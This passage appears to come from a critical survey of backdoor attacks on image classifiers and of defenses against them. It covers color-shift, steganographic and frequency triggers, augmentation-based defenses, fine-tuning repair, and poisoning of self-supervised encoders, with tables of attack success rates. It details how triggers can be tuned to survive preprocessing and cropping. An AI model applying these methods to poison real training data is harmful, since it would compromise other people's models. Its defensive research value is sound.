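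Ordinary light might activate the backdoor by accident. In a physical test, Jiang and colleagues used a phone's flashlight as the trigger and reported an ASR above 98%, but they did not give the number of photographs. They also did not measure how the model labels clean pictures that happen to have a similar tint. The loss of clean accuracy suggests that it mislabels some of them. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 71.67% without an attack to 69.11% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 66.53% at 10%.

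### A second comparison, including JPEG

*M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) hides gray versions of ordinary training images inside other images. Each hidden image belongs to the class that the attacker wants the network to predict. The attack can have several target classes and several triggers for each. Much as in Poison Ink, an embedding network hides the image and another network has to recover it, but there are no random transformations between the two networks.

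They compared their attack with three others on CIFAR-10. Input-Aware generates a different visible pattern for each picture. One-to-N puts a small square in the corner and varies its pixel values to select the target. The last column shows their own attack with one target and one trigger. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Operation | Input-Aware | WaNet | One-to-N | M-to-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
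| None | 99.32 | 99.86 | 87.35 | 99.76 |
| Flip | 74.26 | 76.29 | 57.87 | 97.18 |
| Rotation | 75.71 | 17.17 | 51.68 | 95.30 |
| ShrinkPad | 78.60 | 99.69 | 12.91 | 93.98 |
| Crop and resize | 81.65 | 99.01 | 87.62 | 96.51 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 68.33 | 47.37 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 1.80 | 0.48 | 57.71 | 44.77 |

Hou and colleagues' trigger does well against every operation that moves pixels, but JPEG compression halves its ASR. They acknowledge that it is weaker under strong compression than One-to-N's visible square, and attribute this to the high frequencies in their subtle changes. Elsewhere they call an attack robust to an operation if its ASR stays above 50%, a standard their own attack fails under JPEG. Their summary of the attack's strengths doesn't mention JPEG.

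Using several triggers would not obviously help against JPEG compression. Hou and colleagues argue that a defender has to destroy all of them, but JPEG acts on the whole image and would damage every trigger hidden in this way. With four targets, the ASR at quality 75 was 47.65%, almost the same as with one target.

The table includes no clean accuracies, so some operations may also have damaged the classifier. WaNet fails under JPEG at quality 75 in both this study and *Color Backdoor*. Its success rates of 0.55% and 13.05% are both close to the floor, which depends on whether the experimenters count images of the target class. The results conflict under ShrinkPad, where Hou and colleagues measured 99.69% and *Color Backdoor* reports 57.13%. The *Color Backdoor* appendix also reports 99.06% on GTSRB and 15.77% on CIFAR-100. A ranking of attacks under ShrinkPad can therefore depend heavily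 on the dataset or the details of the setup.

This comparison doesn't include Poison Ink or Color Backdoor. M-to-N's result is still the closest indication of how Poison Ink might perform under JPEG, since both attacks use a network to hide an image and change the pixels by similarly small amounts. Poison Ink may do worse than M-to-N, though, because it relies on color, while M-to-N hides a gray image.

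### Stealth and robustness side by side

The figures below are for CIFAR-10. Those for Poison Ink come from training without transformed triggers.

| | Poison Ink | Color Backdoor | M-to-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, no operation | 99.92% | 97.55% | 99.76% |
| ASR, ShrinkPad | 39.82% | 93.61% | 93.98% |
| ASR, JPEG at quality 75 | Not tested | 96.89% | 47.37% |
| PSNR | 42.95 dB | At least 20 dB | 45.87 dB |
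| Human inspection test | 46.67% wrong (chance is 50%) | None | None |
| Detectors tried | STRIP, Neural Cleanse, Activation Clustering and others | STRIP, Neural Cleanse, Spectral Signature, heatmaps | STRIP, Neural Cleanse, heatmaps, a classifier of whole models |

Color Backdoor has the best record under preprocessing but the weakest evidence of invisibility. Poison Ink and M-to-N change the pixels far less, but for each there is an operation that defeats it or that its designers did not test. All of these figures come from the attacks' own designers. The journal version of *Color Backdoor* repeats the conference version's preprocessing results, so it is not a second measurement.

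None of the three studies trained a classifier to look for traces in the frequency spectrum, the method that detected Li, Chen and Chen's uneven compression. This would be a natural test for Poison Ink and M-to-N, which hide their signals in fine detail. Zhang and colleagues also left out Spectral Signature, arguing that defenders rarely have the full training set. Yet they tested Activation Clustering, which also needs the full training set and groups its images by the network's internal responses. It correctly identified the target class but could not separate the poisoned images in that class from the clean ones.

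Color Backdoor omits a much simpler check. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, about a third of the images labeled with the target class carry the same color shift. A defender with the training set could compare the average colors of the classes, or look for two separate groups of colors within one class. Jiang and colleagues did try STRIP, which failed because blending a clean picture into a triggered one dilutes the color shift, so the network's prediction changes as it would for a clean image. The same blending, used as preprocessing, might therefore stop the attack, but only if the classifier could still recognize the blended pictures.

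## Augmentation as a defense

Blending pictures might stop Color Backdoor at test time. It is also a common augmentation during training because it often makes classifiers more accurate. If it also kept a network from learning a trigger, the victim would get a defense with almost no downside. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested this with mixup and CutMix in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. Later studies used augmentation to repair networks that already had a backdoor.

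### Mixup and CutMix

Both methods combine two training pictures, x_i and x_j, and their labels, y_i and y_j. Each label is a list with one number per class, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Mixup computes

x̃ = λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j

ỹ = λ y_i + (1 − λ) y_j

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.7, a truck and a deer become a double exposure that is 70% truck, with a label of 0.7 for "truck" and 0.3 for "deer".

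CutMix mixes the labels in the same way but pastes part of one picture over the other:

x̃ = M ⊗ x_i + (1 − M) ⊗ x_j

M is 0 inside a randomly placed box and 1 everywhere else. The sides of the box are √(1 − λ) times those of the picture. At λ = 0.75, a 32-pixel-wide truck picture gets a 16-pixel-wide box from a deer picture, covering a quarter of its area, and the label becomes 0.75 "truck" and 0.25 "deer". Borgnia and colleagues drew λ uniformly.

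### A patch on one class

Borgnia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 4×4 patch added to images of one randomly chosen target class. This is a clean-label attack because the labels stayed correct, but a simple one that does nothing to make the images harder to classify. They measured the ASR on patched images from one other class. The table gives percentages averaged over four runs.

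| Training | ASR, all target images patched | Clean accuracy | ASR, 10% of target images patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 85 | 57 | 94 |
| Mixup | 100 | 85 | 42 | 95 |
| CutMix | 36 | 94 | 23 | 95 |

They suggest that under mixup the network can still associate the patch with its class, whereas CutMix may cut the patch apart. Suppose the target class is "truck" and every truck has the patch in the same place. When mixup blends a truck with a picture from another class, it fades the patch to a fraction λ of its strength and gives "truck" a weight of λ in the label. If both pictures are trucks, the two faded patches add up to a full one and the label is entirely "truck". The strength of the patch therefore always matches the correct weight for "truck", so the network can predict that weight from the patch alone.

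CutMix makes the patch a poor predictor of the label, so the network has to learn what trucks look like. If the pasted box covers the patch, the picture can still be labeled 75% "truck" with no patch visible. If the box copies a patch from a truck picture into a deer picture, the patch keeps its full strength, but the label is perhaps 25% "truck".

How often the box covers the patch depends on the patch's position, which Borgnia and colleagues do not specify. Averaged over all values of λ, the box covers a pixel at the center of the image half the time, but a corner pixel only one-eighth of the time.

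### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

According to the abstract, CutMix raised clean accuracy by 9 points while weakening the attack. That gain comes entirely from the setting in which every truck in the training set has the patch. A network trained on such data can recognize trucks by the patch and may then fail on the ordinary trucks in the test set. Trucks are a tenth of the test images. If the network gets all of them wrong and about 94% of the rest right, its accuracy is about 85%, which matches the figure in the table. CutMix forces the network to learn to recognize trucks without the patch, which recovers the 9 points.

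A real attacker would avoid this setting, because a user would notice in the first test that the classifier cannot recognize one of its ten classes. When only 10% of the target class is patched (500 images, or 1% of the whole training set), the network still has 4,500 ordinary trucks to learn from, and CutMix raised clean accuracy by only 1 point. It still reduced the ASR from 57% to 23%, which is useful given that accuracy did not suffer. But a network with 95% clean accuracy should rarely mistake images of one class for another specific class, so an ASR of 23% means the backdoor clearly still works.

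### Adaptive tests without a trigger

The paper also tests attackers who prepare for the augmentation, but it does so with Witches' Brew, a targeted poisoning attack, not a backdoor. Witches' Brew slightly alters 1% of the training images to make the network misclassify one particular test image, which carries no trigger. Mixup lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to 45%, but the rate was 72% when the attacker computed the alterations on a network trained with mixup. Against CutMix, preparing in the same way lowered the success rate from 75% to 60%.

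These figures are weak evidence of how well a backdoor attacker prepared for these defenses would do. Witches' Brew depends on faint changes spread over the training images, all of which the attacker can adjust, whereas a patch has to remain a recognizable shape. Borgnia and colleagues did not test a larger patch or one covering the whole image, and CutMix would leave parts of an image-wide pattern intact outside the pasted box.

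### How DeepSweep chooses its transformations

CutMix can help only the person who trains the network. *DEEPSWEEP* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a defense for someone who receives a finished network and suspects a backdoor. The defender first fine-tunes the network, training it a little further on transformed clean images, and then transforms every incoming image before classification.

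The transformations came from a search over 71 functions. Twenty-two of these move or drop pixels, 16 compress the image or reduce its range of values, and 27 add noise or change brightness, color or sharpness. The other six come from research on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to make a network misclassify them.

The search used three backdoored networks, one triggered by a watermark across the whole picture, one by a visible pattern in the corner, and one by an invisible perturbation. Qiu and colleagues kept only the functions that left clean accuracy above 70% on all three networks, then ranked them by the average ASR after the transformation. Even the best function, a random combination of shifting, rotation and scaling, left an average ASR of 58.3%.

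They therefore combined the six best functions for fine-tuning. Three of these distort or move the image, and one of them works much like ShrinkPad. The other three use a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood. This can remove a few odd pixels completely, whereas averaging would spread them into their neighbors.

For incoming images, Qiu and colleagues tried every combination of the six transformations and chose two of the median filters followed by the random shift, rotation and scaling. This smaller set worked slightly better than all six and reduced accuracy less.

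### Results on eight attacks

They then tested the defense on five more attacks that had played no part in the search. All figures are in percent.

| Trigger | Dataset | Used in search | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible perturbation | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 98.5 | 18.0 | 90.0 | 81.0 |
| Computed corner pattern | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 99.0 | 8.0 | 89.5 | 82.5 |
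| Watermark | PubFig faces | Yes | 100 | 1.0 | 96.0 | 91.0 |
| Watermark | CIFAR-10 | No | 100 | 4.5 | 83.0 | 78.5 |
| Colored square | CIFAR-10 | No | 100 | 4.0 | 88.0 | 78.0 |
| Colored square | PubFig faces | No | 100 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 87.0 |
| White square | GTSRB | No | 98.5 | 3.5 | 96.0 | 90.5 |
| White square, each class to the next | CIFAR-10 | No | 67.0 | 2.0 | 87.5 | 76.5 |

On average, the ASR fell from 95.4% to 5.3% and clean accuracy from 90.7% to 83.1%. ShrinkPad-4 had almost the same clean accuracy in this comparison, 83.7%, but left an average ASR of 50.2%. (Another table in the paper gives 18.0% for the CIFAR-10 watermark. That row repeats the invisible trigger's numbers and doesn't fit the paper's own average, so it is probably a copying error.)

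Each figure comes from only 200 images, so the 18.0% has a margin of error of about 5 points. More importantly, none of the five new attacks had an invisible trigger, so the table is good evidence that the defense carries over to new visible triggers but no evidence about new invisible ones. The only invisible trigger tested was one of the three that the search had used to choose the transformations, and it still gave the worst result.

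DeepSweep performed less well in independent tests by Jiang and colleagues, where it only slightly weakened Color Backdoor and left even BadNets with an ASR above 50%.

### The clean data it needs

The defender needs 10,000 clean images for five rounds of fine-tuning. For CIFAR-10, that is a fifth of the training set. The PubFig training set has only 11,070 images, so the defender needs about 90% as many clean images as the attacker used to train the network. With that much clean data, the defender could train a new network instead of fine-tuning the suspect one.

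The search also needs triggered images from known attacks, to measure which transformations lower the ASR. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, object that this assumes the defender knows the trigger. This objection applies when a new kind of trigger gets through and the defender has to search again, but a defender can use the finished set of transformations against an unknown trigger, as the five additional attacks show.

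Qiu and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks but do not test any. They argue that an attacker cannot predict the transformations' exact effect because they are partly random, and they suggest switching between several sets of transformations. Randomness did not protect ShrinkPad, which stopped working once Li, Zhai and colleagues trained the backdoor on random draws of the same transformations. DeepSweep would be harder to beat in this way because the backdoor also has to survive the fine-tuning, but this still needs to be tested.

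### Crops and flips during repair

Even the simplest augmentation can determine whether a repair works. In *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022) repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with several methods, using clean images equal to 5% of the training set. One method, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), fine-tunes the network to match the attention maps of a second network, the teacher. These maps record where in the picture a network's inner layers respond most strongly.

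Against an attack with a 3×3 corner trigger, NAD left an ASR of 91.08% when the fine-tuning images were unaltered and 5.14% when they were randomly cropped and flipped. Against SIG, the sine-wave attack, it left an ASR of 84.32% without augmentation and 6.81% with it. NAD's clean accuracy against SIG was almost the same either way, at 81.43% and 81.79%.

A plausible reason is that a backdoored network already classifies clean images well. Fine-tuning changes weights to reduce errors, so if there are few errors, the weights that respond to the trigger may hardly change. Crops and flips keep producing images that the network misclassifies. Yue and colleagues had trained these networks without augmentation, so the training data had not included shifted or mirrored copies.

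But this can't be the whole reason, because they also repaired networks that had seen crops and flips during the original training, and the repair worked better. Ordinary fine-tuning left SIG with an ASR of 2.59% in those networks, compared with 68.17% in the networks trained without augmentation. The second group of networks also trained for twice as long, so augmentation may not explain all of the difference. Training on transformed triggers made the 2020 attacks survive changes to the image, and it would be useful to know whether such training also makes a backdoor easier to remove.

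Not every repair method depends on augmentation. Yue and colleagues' method reconstructs a trigger from the network, then trains the network to treat images with that trigger like clean ones. After this repair, SIG's ASR was 3.56% with crops and flips and 1.66% without them. Fine-tuning and NAD, which don't use a reconstructed trigger, needed the augmentation most. Comparisons between repair methods can therefore mislead if experimenters augment the images for some methods but not others.

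### Mixup on clean images

Karim and colleagues use mixup as a substitute for the unknown trigger. If defenders knew the trigger, they could teach the network to ignore it by adding it to clean images, keeping the correct labels and fine-tuning on the result. Without the trigger, they can still blend other photographs into the clean images and train the network to tolerate the disturbance.

They support this with a theorem about two-class networks. It states that

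L_mix ≥ average of ℓ(y, f(x + δ)), provided ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L_mix is the loss on the mixed images, and the right side is the loss when a trigger δ is added to clean images x and the correct labels y are kept. The limit ε depends on the images, the network and how strongly mixup blends the images. If the inequality holds, lowering the mixup loss far enough must also lower the loss on triggered images, which removes the backdoor.

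The proof has a gap, however. Karim and colleagues assume that the network reacts less strongly to the trigger than to the image, and they justify this by saying that it is the goal of the repair. But a backdoored network reacts very strongly to its trigger. The assumption describes the network after a successful repair, so the theorem cannot guarantee that the repair will succeed, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

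The method keeps the original weights fixed and multiplies each neuron's weights by one adjustable number that is at most 1. This makes it harder for the network to memorize a small set of clean images and forget everything else. On CIFAR-10, 500 clean images were enough. The table gives results, in percent, for four attacks whose triggers are meant to be invisible. ISSBA and LIRA generate a different faint pattern for each image.

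| Attack | ASR before | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, mixup method | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, plain fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, mixup method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 98.64 | 8.73 | 2.38 | 92.29 | 89.14 | 89.65 |
| ISSBA | 99.80 | 5.75 | 4.24 | 92.80 | 87.52 | 90.18 |
| LIRA | 99.25 | 7.12 | 1.53 | 92.15 | 88.16 | 90.57 |
| BppAttack | 99.70 | 5.48 | 5.04 | 93.82 | 94.73 | 91.78 |

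The repaired networks hardly respond to invisible triggers, but plain fine-tuning had already removed most of the backdoor. Mixup lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by a further 0.4 to 6.4 points. At least in these tests, invisible triggers therefore seem easy to remove from a network by fine-tuning, even though several are hard to remove from an image without damaging it.

The results also held on larger problems. The method reduced WaNet's ASR to 3.48% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images, and to 3.63% in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The repair was weaker with only one clean image per class. On full ImageNet, repair with one image per class left ISSBA with an ASR of 17.43% and cut clean accuracy from 74.38% to 61.03%.

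### The choice of augmentation

Karim and colleagues also replaced mixup with other augmentations in the same repair method. Cutout blanks out a box in the picture, AugMix blends several altered versions of one picture, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations one after another. The table gives the ASR, in percent, on CIFAR-10 after the repair.

| Augmentation | BadNets | SIG | Blended |
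|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 1.74 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| CutMix | 7.42 | 6.31 | 99.58 |
| Cutout | 5.33 | 5.34 | 100 |
| AugMix | 6.13 | 5.17 | 100 |
| RandAugment | 35.35 | 4.83 | 58.48 |

The blended attack here overlays random noise on the whole picture at α = 0.2. Mixup does nearly the same thing with another training picture instead of noise, and the stamping formula becomes the mixup formula if the trigger t is that picture and α is the same everywhere. Mixup therefore trains the network to recognize a picture under a faint overlay. CutMix and Cutout never present such an overlay because they leave the pixels outside the box unchanged.

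This account is incomplete, because plain fine-tuning of all the weights reduced the blended attack's success rate to 4.81% without any overlay. Adjusting only one number per neuron may be too limited to remove this backdoor unless the training images favor its removal.

Mixup removed the BadNets patch here, but in the experiment of Borgnia and colleagues it left a patch with an ASR of 100%. The results differ because Borgnia and colleagues mixed poisoned images, so every faded patch came with a matching share of the target label. A repair uses only clean images, so mixing them gives the network no further examples that connect the patch with the target.

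Karim and colleagues did not test the most relevant adaptive attacker, one who prepares the trigger for mixup itself, for example by training on mixed pictures that contain it. Their adaptive test instead assumes an attacker who tries to hide the backdoor in the network's early layers, because the repair changes the later ones more. This attack hardly worked even before the repair. With 75% of the data poisoned, the ASR was above 93%, but clean accuracy was only about 25%.

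### Removing a trigger and removing a backdoor

An operator can filter incoming images to try to remove the trigger, but this leaves the network unchanged, so an intact trigger will still activate the backdoor. Fine-tuning is meant to remove the backdoor itself, so that even an intact trigger has no effect. DeepSweep does both, and its final ASR does not show how much each contributed to the defense.

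For the colored square on PubFig faces, the complete defense of Qiu and colleagues, which fine-tunes the network and transforms the test images, left an ASR of 1.5%. When they fine-tuned the network but did not transform the test images, the ASR was 100%. The protection against this trigger therefore came entirely from transforming the input. If the operator later switched to milder preprocessing, or gave the network to someone who used none, the attack would work again. For the watermark on the same dataset, however, fine-tuning alone brought the ASR to zero.

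An attacker may also get past a filter by changing the trigger. In *Checkerboard*, doubling the coarse trigger's strength at test time overcame JPEG compression at quality 75. The network already contained the backdoor, but the weaker trigger did not activate it reliably after compression.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that quite different patterns can activate the same backdoor. They divide the network into the layers that turn a picture into a list of features and the last layer, which turns those features into a label. Adding the trigger shifts the features, and they estimate the direction of the shift as

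d = (μ_triggered − μ_clean) / ‖μ_triggered − μ_clean‖

where the two μ are the average features of triggered and clean images. For a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, they took the features of 100 clean images and moved them along d without changing the pictures. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the trigger's usual shift. The last layer responds to the shift, whatever caused it, so any change to the pixels that produces a similar shift should work as a trigger.

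They then searched for such changes in CIFAR-10 networks repaired with NAD or with BAN, a method that fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons. For each image, the search computes a small perturbation that makes the target label more likely and moves the features along d. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Backdoor | Original trigger after NAD | Computed perturbation after NAD | Original trigger after BAN | Computed perturbation after BAN |
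|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.92 | 63.38 | 11.73 | 80.88 |
| Blended | 7.86 | 79.11 | 9.44 | 87.48 |
| WaNet | 10.37 | 68.06 | 8.58 | 81.96 |
| Input-Aware | 10.43 | 85.02 | 21.13 | 74.22 |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs suppressed the original triggers but left the backdoor in place. Their figures do not establish this, because they do not report running the same search on a network that never had a backdoor. Small perturbations computed from a network's weights can make most ordinary image classifiers output a chosen label, so without that comparison it is unclear how much of the 63–87% comes from the backdoor.

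They respond to this problem by arguing that the perturbations move the features in the backdoor's direction. But that direction leads toward the target label, and a perturbation that makes any network output that label, even one without a backdoor, would probably move its features partly the same way. Also, when they computed perturbations that only had to cause some error, the backdoored networks output the target label less often than most other labels. If the backdoor had made that label much easier to reach from ordinary pictures, it should have come up more often.

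These perturbations also require far more of the attacker than a sticker or a watermark, because the attacker needs the repaired network's weights and has to compute a new perturbation for every picture. Abad and colleagues did not test input filters, arguing that such filters cannot stop a trigger they were not designed for. That claim is too strong, since blurring and compression act on the whole picture and could also damage a faint computed perturbation.

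A backdoor can remain after its trigger seems to have stopped working. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison of defenses, fine-pruning lowered the ASR of the white square on the GTSRB network to 2.0%. They then fine-tuned the pruned network for one round on clean images, and the ASR rose to 54.5%. For the CIFAR-10 watermark, it rose from 19.5% to 65.0%. The network could not have learned the backdoor from clean images, so pruning had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

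## Backdoors in self-supervised training, which depends on augmentation

In the experiments so far, augmentation was optional for the victim. Self-supervised learning trains on unlabeled images, and in its most common form, augmentation provides the training signal. The network learns only from images altered by strong random changes, so a trigger in the training data has to survive those changes at every step.

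### Two views of one picture

The common form is contrastive learning. For each picture x, the training program draws two random augmentations, A₁ and A₂, and adjusts a network F to increase

s(F(A₁(x)), F(A₂(x)))

The encoder F turns a picture into a list of features, and s measures how similar two lists are. Two crops of one photo of a truck should get nearly the same features, even if one shows a wheel and the other the cab. Some methods, such as SimCLR and MoCo, also push the features of different pictures apart. Someone then trains a small classifier on the encoder's features with a labeled dataset, which can be much smaller than the unlabeled one.

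The augmentations are severe. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the settings for five methods. They change the colors of 80% of the views, turn 20% gray and mirror half. The smallest crops cover a fifth of the picture in some methods and less in others. Some versions also blur the views.

Augmentation can defeat a trigger by removing it, as when a crop leaves out the patch, or by making changes that resemble it. For example, an encoder trained to give an image the same features before and after a color shift learns to ignore color shifts, including one that an attacker wants to use as a trigger.

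Without labels to change, the attacker needs another way to tie the trigger to a class. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) separates attackers who only add images to the training data from those who control the encoder's training. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) studies the same problem in networks that sort unlabeled images into groups.

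### A patch on half of one class

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a 50×50-pixel colored patch at random positions on half the images of one class in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The patched images (about 650) made up 0.5% of the training set. They trained ResNet-18 encoders with MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, which all match two views, and then trained a classifier on 1% of the labeled images. They repeated this for ten pairs of target class and patch.

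On average, the classifier assigned 461 of the 4,950 patched test images from other classes to the target with MoCo v2, 830 with MSF and 1,442 with BYOL. These counts correspond to ASRs of about 9%, 17% and 29%. The attack did not reduce clean accuracy. Results varied widely between targets. With BYOL, the count was 289 (6%) for vacuum cleaners and 3,682 (74%) for gas masks. Each target had its own patch, so it is unclear whether the class or the patch caused the difference.

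Saha and colleagues then changed MoCo v2's training so that the patch appeared in only one of the two views. The average count fell from 461 to 52. They suggest that a patch visible in both views is an easy feature to match, and that the encoder learns it as part of the target class because it never appears elsewhere. When only one view contains the patch, the encoder can still match the views by the dog in both, and it matches them best by ignoring the patch.

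### The chance that a crop contains the patch

Cropping often removes part or all of a patch from at least one of the two views. A 16×16 crop, which covers a quarter of a 32×32-pixel picture, can sit in 17 × 17 = 289 positions. If the picture has a 5×5 patch in the middle, 144 of those positions (12 × 12, or 50%) contain the whole patch. If the patch is in a corner, only one position (0.3%) does.

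The program draws the two crops independently, so the chance that both contain the patch is 25% if the patch is in the middle of the image and about 1 in 83,500 if it is in the corner. For a patch at a random position, a given crop contains it 18% of the time, and both crops do about 5% of the time. Real training varies the size of the crops, and larger crops help the attacker. All 25 positions of a 28×28 crop contain the central patch, but still only one contains the whole corner patch.

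Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, measured how the trigger's position affects the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. A small patch at random positions had an ASR of 33.2%, while the same kind of patch in the lower right corner had 10.5%, which is about chance for ten classes. In the supervised experiments of 2020, a square in that corner had an ASR of 100%.

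### A color ripple across the whole picture

Li, Pang and colleagues designed the CTRL attack to avoid this problem. Like FTrojan, it strengthens two frequencies in a picture's color components. This adds a faint, regular ripple to the whole picture, so any crop contains some of it. The attacker adds the ripple to images of the target class and leaves the training to the victim.

The table compares CTRL with the two patches when each attack poisoned 1% of the whole training set. The figures are percentages, in the order SimCLR / BYOL / SimSiam. The ImageNet-100 images were 64×64 pixels.

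| Dataset | ASR, corner patch | ASR, randomly placed patch | ASR, CTRL | Clean accuracy, CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.5 / 11.2 / 10.7 | 33.2 / 46.2 / 53.1 | 85.3 / 61.9 / 74.9 | 80.5 / 82.2 / 82.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.2 / 1.2 / 1.2 | 4.2 / 6.3 / 4.9 | 68.8 / 42.3 / 83.9 | 47.6 / 50.8 / 52.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | 1.1 / 1.2 / 1.3 | 10.2 / 7.6 / 5.5 | 20.4 / 37.9 / 39.2 | 42.2 / 45.9 / 40.2 |

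CTRL did best in every setting, but its ASR on ImageNet-100 was below 40%. The ASR of at least 99% on CIFAR-10 claimed in the abstract depends on a much stronger trigger at test time. In the test behind that claim, the ripple had a strength of 50 in the training images. The ASR was 36% when the ripple was equally strong in the test images and 99% when it was five times as strong. For the table's figures, the ripple was twice as strong in the test images as in the training images.

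The grayscale augmentation does remove the ripple, because it discards the color components that contain it. If each view is turned gray with a probability of 0.2, both views keep the trigger 64% of the time, far more often than two small crops both contain a patch. JPEG compression before training could be a greater threat to CTRL, since it defeated FTrojan's similar trigger.

Li, Pang and colleagues explain the attack with a simplified model in which the features of a triggered picture are a mixture:

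f(x_p) = (1 − m) f(x) + m f(r)

Here x is a picture of the target class, r is the trigger, and m is the trigger's share of the features. Multiplying the features of two views, the second marked with a plus sign, gives three parts:

(1 − m)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + m² f(r)·f(r⁺) + m(1 − m) [ f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺) ]

Training increases the sum of the three terms. Increasing the first makes views of the class more alike, and increasing the second does the same for views of the trigger. The third grows as the features of the class and the trigger become more similar, so increasing it creates the backdoor. Its factor m(1 − m) is largest when m is one half and zero when m is 0 or 1, so the backdoor should fail if the trigger is very faint or very strong.

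Their measurements are consistent with this. As they strengthened the ripple equally in the training and test images, the attack success rate in self-supervised training rose to 100% and then fell to 0%. In supervised training, it rose to about 100% and stayed there. Flynn and colleagues had found that a strong training trigger fails when the test trigger is weaker, but here it fails even when the two are equally strong.

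### Collages that exploit the crop

*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents CorruptEncoder, an attack that uses random cropping to link a trigger patch to a target class. It pastes the patch and an object of that class, such as a dog, side by side on an unrelated background. If one crop shows only the dog and the other only the patch, training pushes the encoder to give the two crops similar features.

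This seems to contradict Saha and colleagues, whose attack failed when only one view contained the patch. But in their test, both views came from a picture of the target class, a dog, so the encoder could usually match them by the animal. It can't do this when a crop shows only the patch and some background.

For square crops with sides of length s, the chance of a useful pair is

p = (1/S) ∫ p₁(s) p₂(s) ds

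where p₁ is the chance that the first crop lies inside the object, p₂ is the chance that the second contains the whole patch without touching the object, and s is equally likely to take any value from 0 to S, the picture's shorter side. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that, for this side-by-side layout, p is highest when the object fills one end of the picture from top to bottom and the patch sits in the middle of the rest. By numerical search, they find that the picture should be about twice as wide as the object.

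Suppose the object is 200×200 pixels, the picture 400×200 and the patch 40×40. A 120-pixel crop can move 280 pixels horizontally and 80 vertically. It lies inside the object in 80/280 of cases, or 29%, and it contains the patch without touching the object equally often, so p₁p₂ is 8%. Averaged over all crop sizes, p is 2.2%, or 4.5% if either crop can contain the patch. MoCo v2 went through the data 200 times in these experiments, so at 4.5% each poisoned image would give about nine useful pairs.

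The experiments used ResNet-18 and MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, with 650 poisoned images (0.5% of the training set). The table gives the ASR, in percent, for classifiers trained on four labeled datasets. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) is an earlier attack that also combines images to exploit cropping.

| Labeled dataset | Patch on target images | CTRL | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
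| Same 100 ImageNet classes | 5.5 | 28.8 | 76.7 | 96.2 |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 14.3 | 20.5 | 53.2 | 89.9 |
| Pets | 4.6 | 35.4 | 45.8 | 72.1 |
| Flowers | 1.0 | 18.0 | 44.4 | 89.0 |

CorruptEncoder needed pictures of only three objects from the target class, whereas the first two attacks used 650 images. Clean accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of an unpoisoned encoder's. The drawback is reduced stealth, which the paper did not measure. A cut-out dog beside a square of random colors would look odd to anyone who opened the file, although few people inspect a large unlabeled dataset.

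### Triggers that look like an augmentation

Zhang, Wang and colleagues let the attacker control the training of SimCLR encoders and tested several triggers that had succeeded in supervised training. WaNet's warp had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 10.9% over six combinations of training and labeled datasets. Two photo filters averaged 25.9% and 21.5%, and CTRL averaged 29.3%. A visible patch, inserted by a different method, reached 96.9%.

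They support their explanation with a theorem. A perfectly trained encoder gives every augmented version of a picture the same features. If the trigger T is itself one of the augmentations, then

F(T(x)) = F(A(x)) for every augmentation A

and a classifier that receives only the features cannot tell a triggered picture from an ordinary one. The theorem covers less than it seems to. It assumes that the encoder remains perfectly trained, but this attacker retrains the encoder and can make it sensitive to T again. WaNet's warp is also not one of the augmentations, only similar to them.

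Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that an encoder trained with SimCLR struggled to separate warped images from augmented ones, though they give no accuracy for this test. An encoder that has learned to match crops of different sizes may well disregard pixels that move a little. The paper's stealth scores rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the warp was too weak. This version of WaNet had a PSNR of 14.2 dB on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the patch's 14.1 dB, so both triggers changed the pixels by similar amounts.

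One filter trigger had an ASR of 73.0% on traffic signs with one encoder and 2.5% with another, so triggers that resemble color changes do not always fail. Color Backdoor's uniform color shift would be an even better test, because random color changes during training closely resemble it.

Their own attack, INACTIVE, trains a network to make a small color change that differs from picture to picture. The training rewards changes that differ from the augmentations in hue, saturation and brightness but keep the picture close to the original. At the same time, the attacker retrains the encoder to give triggered pictures the features of a reference picture from the target class. The average ASR was 99.1%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 73%.

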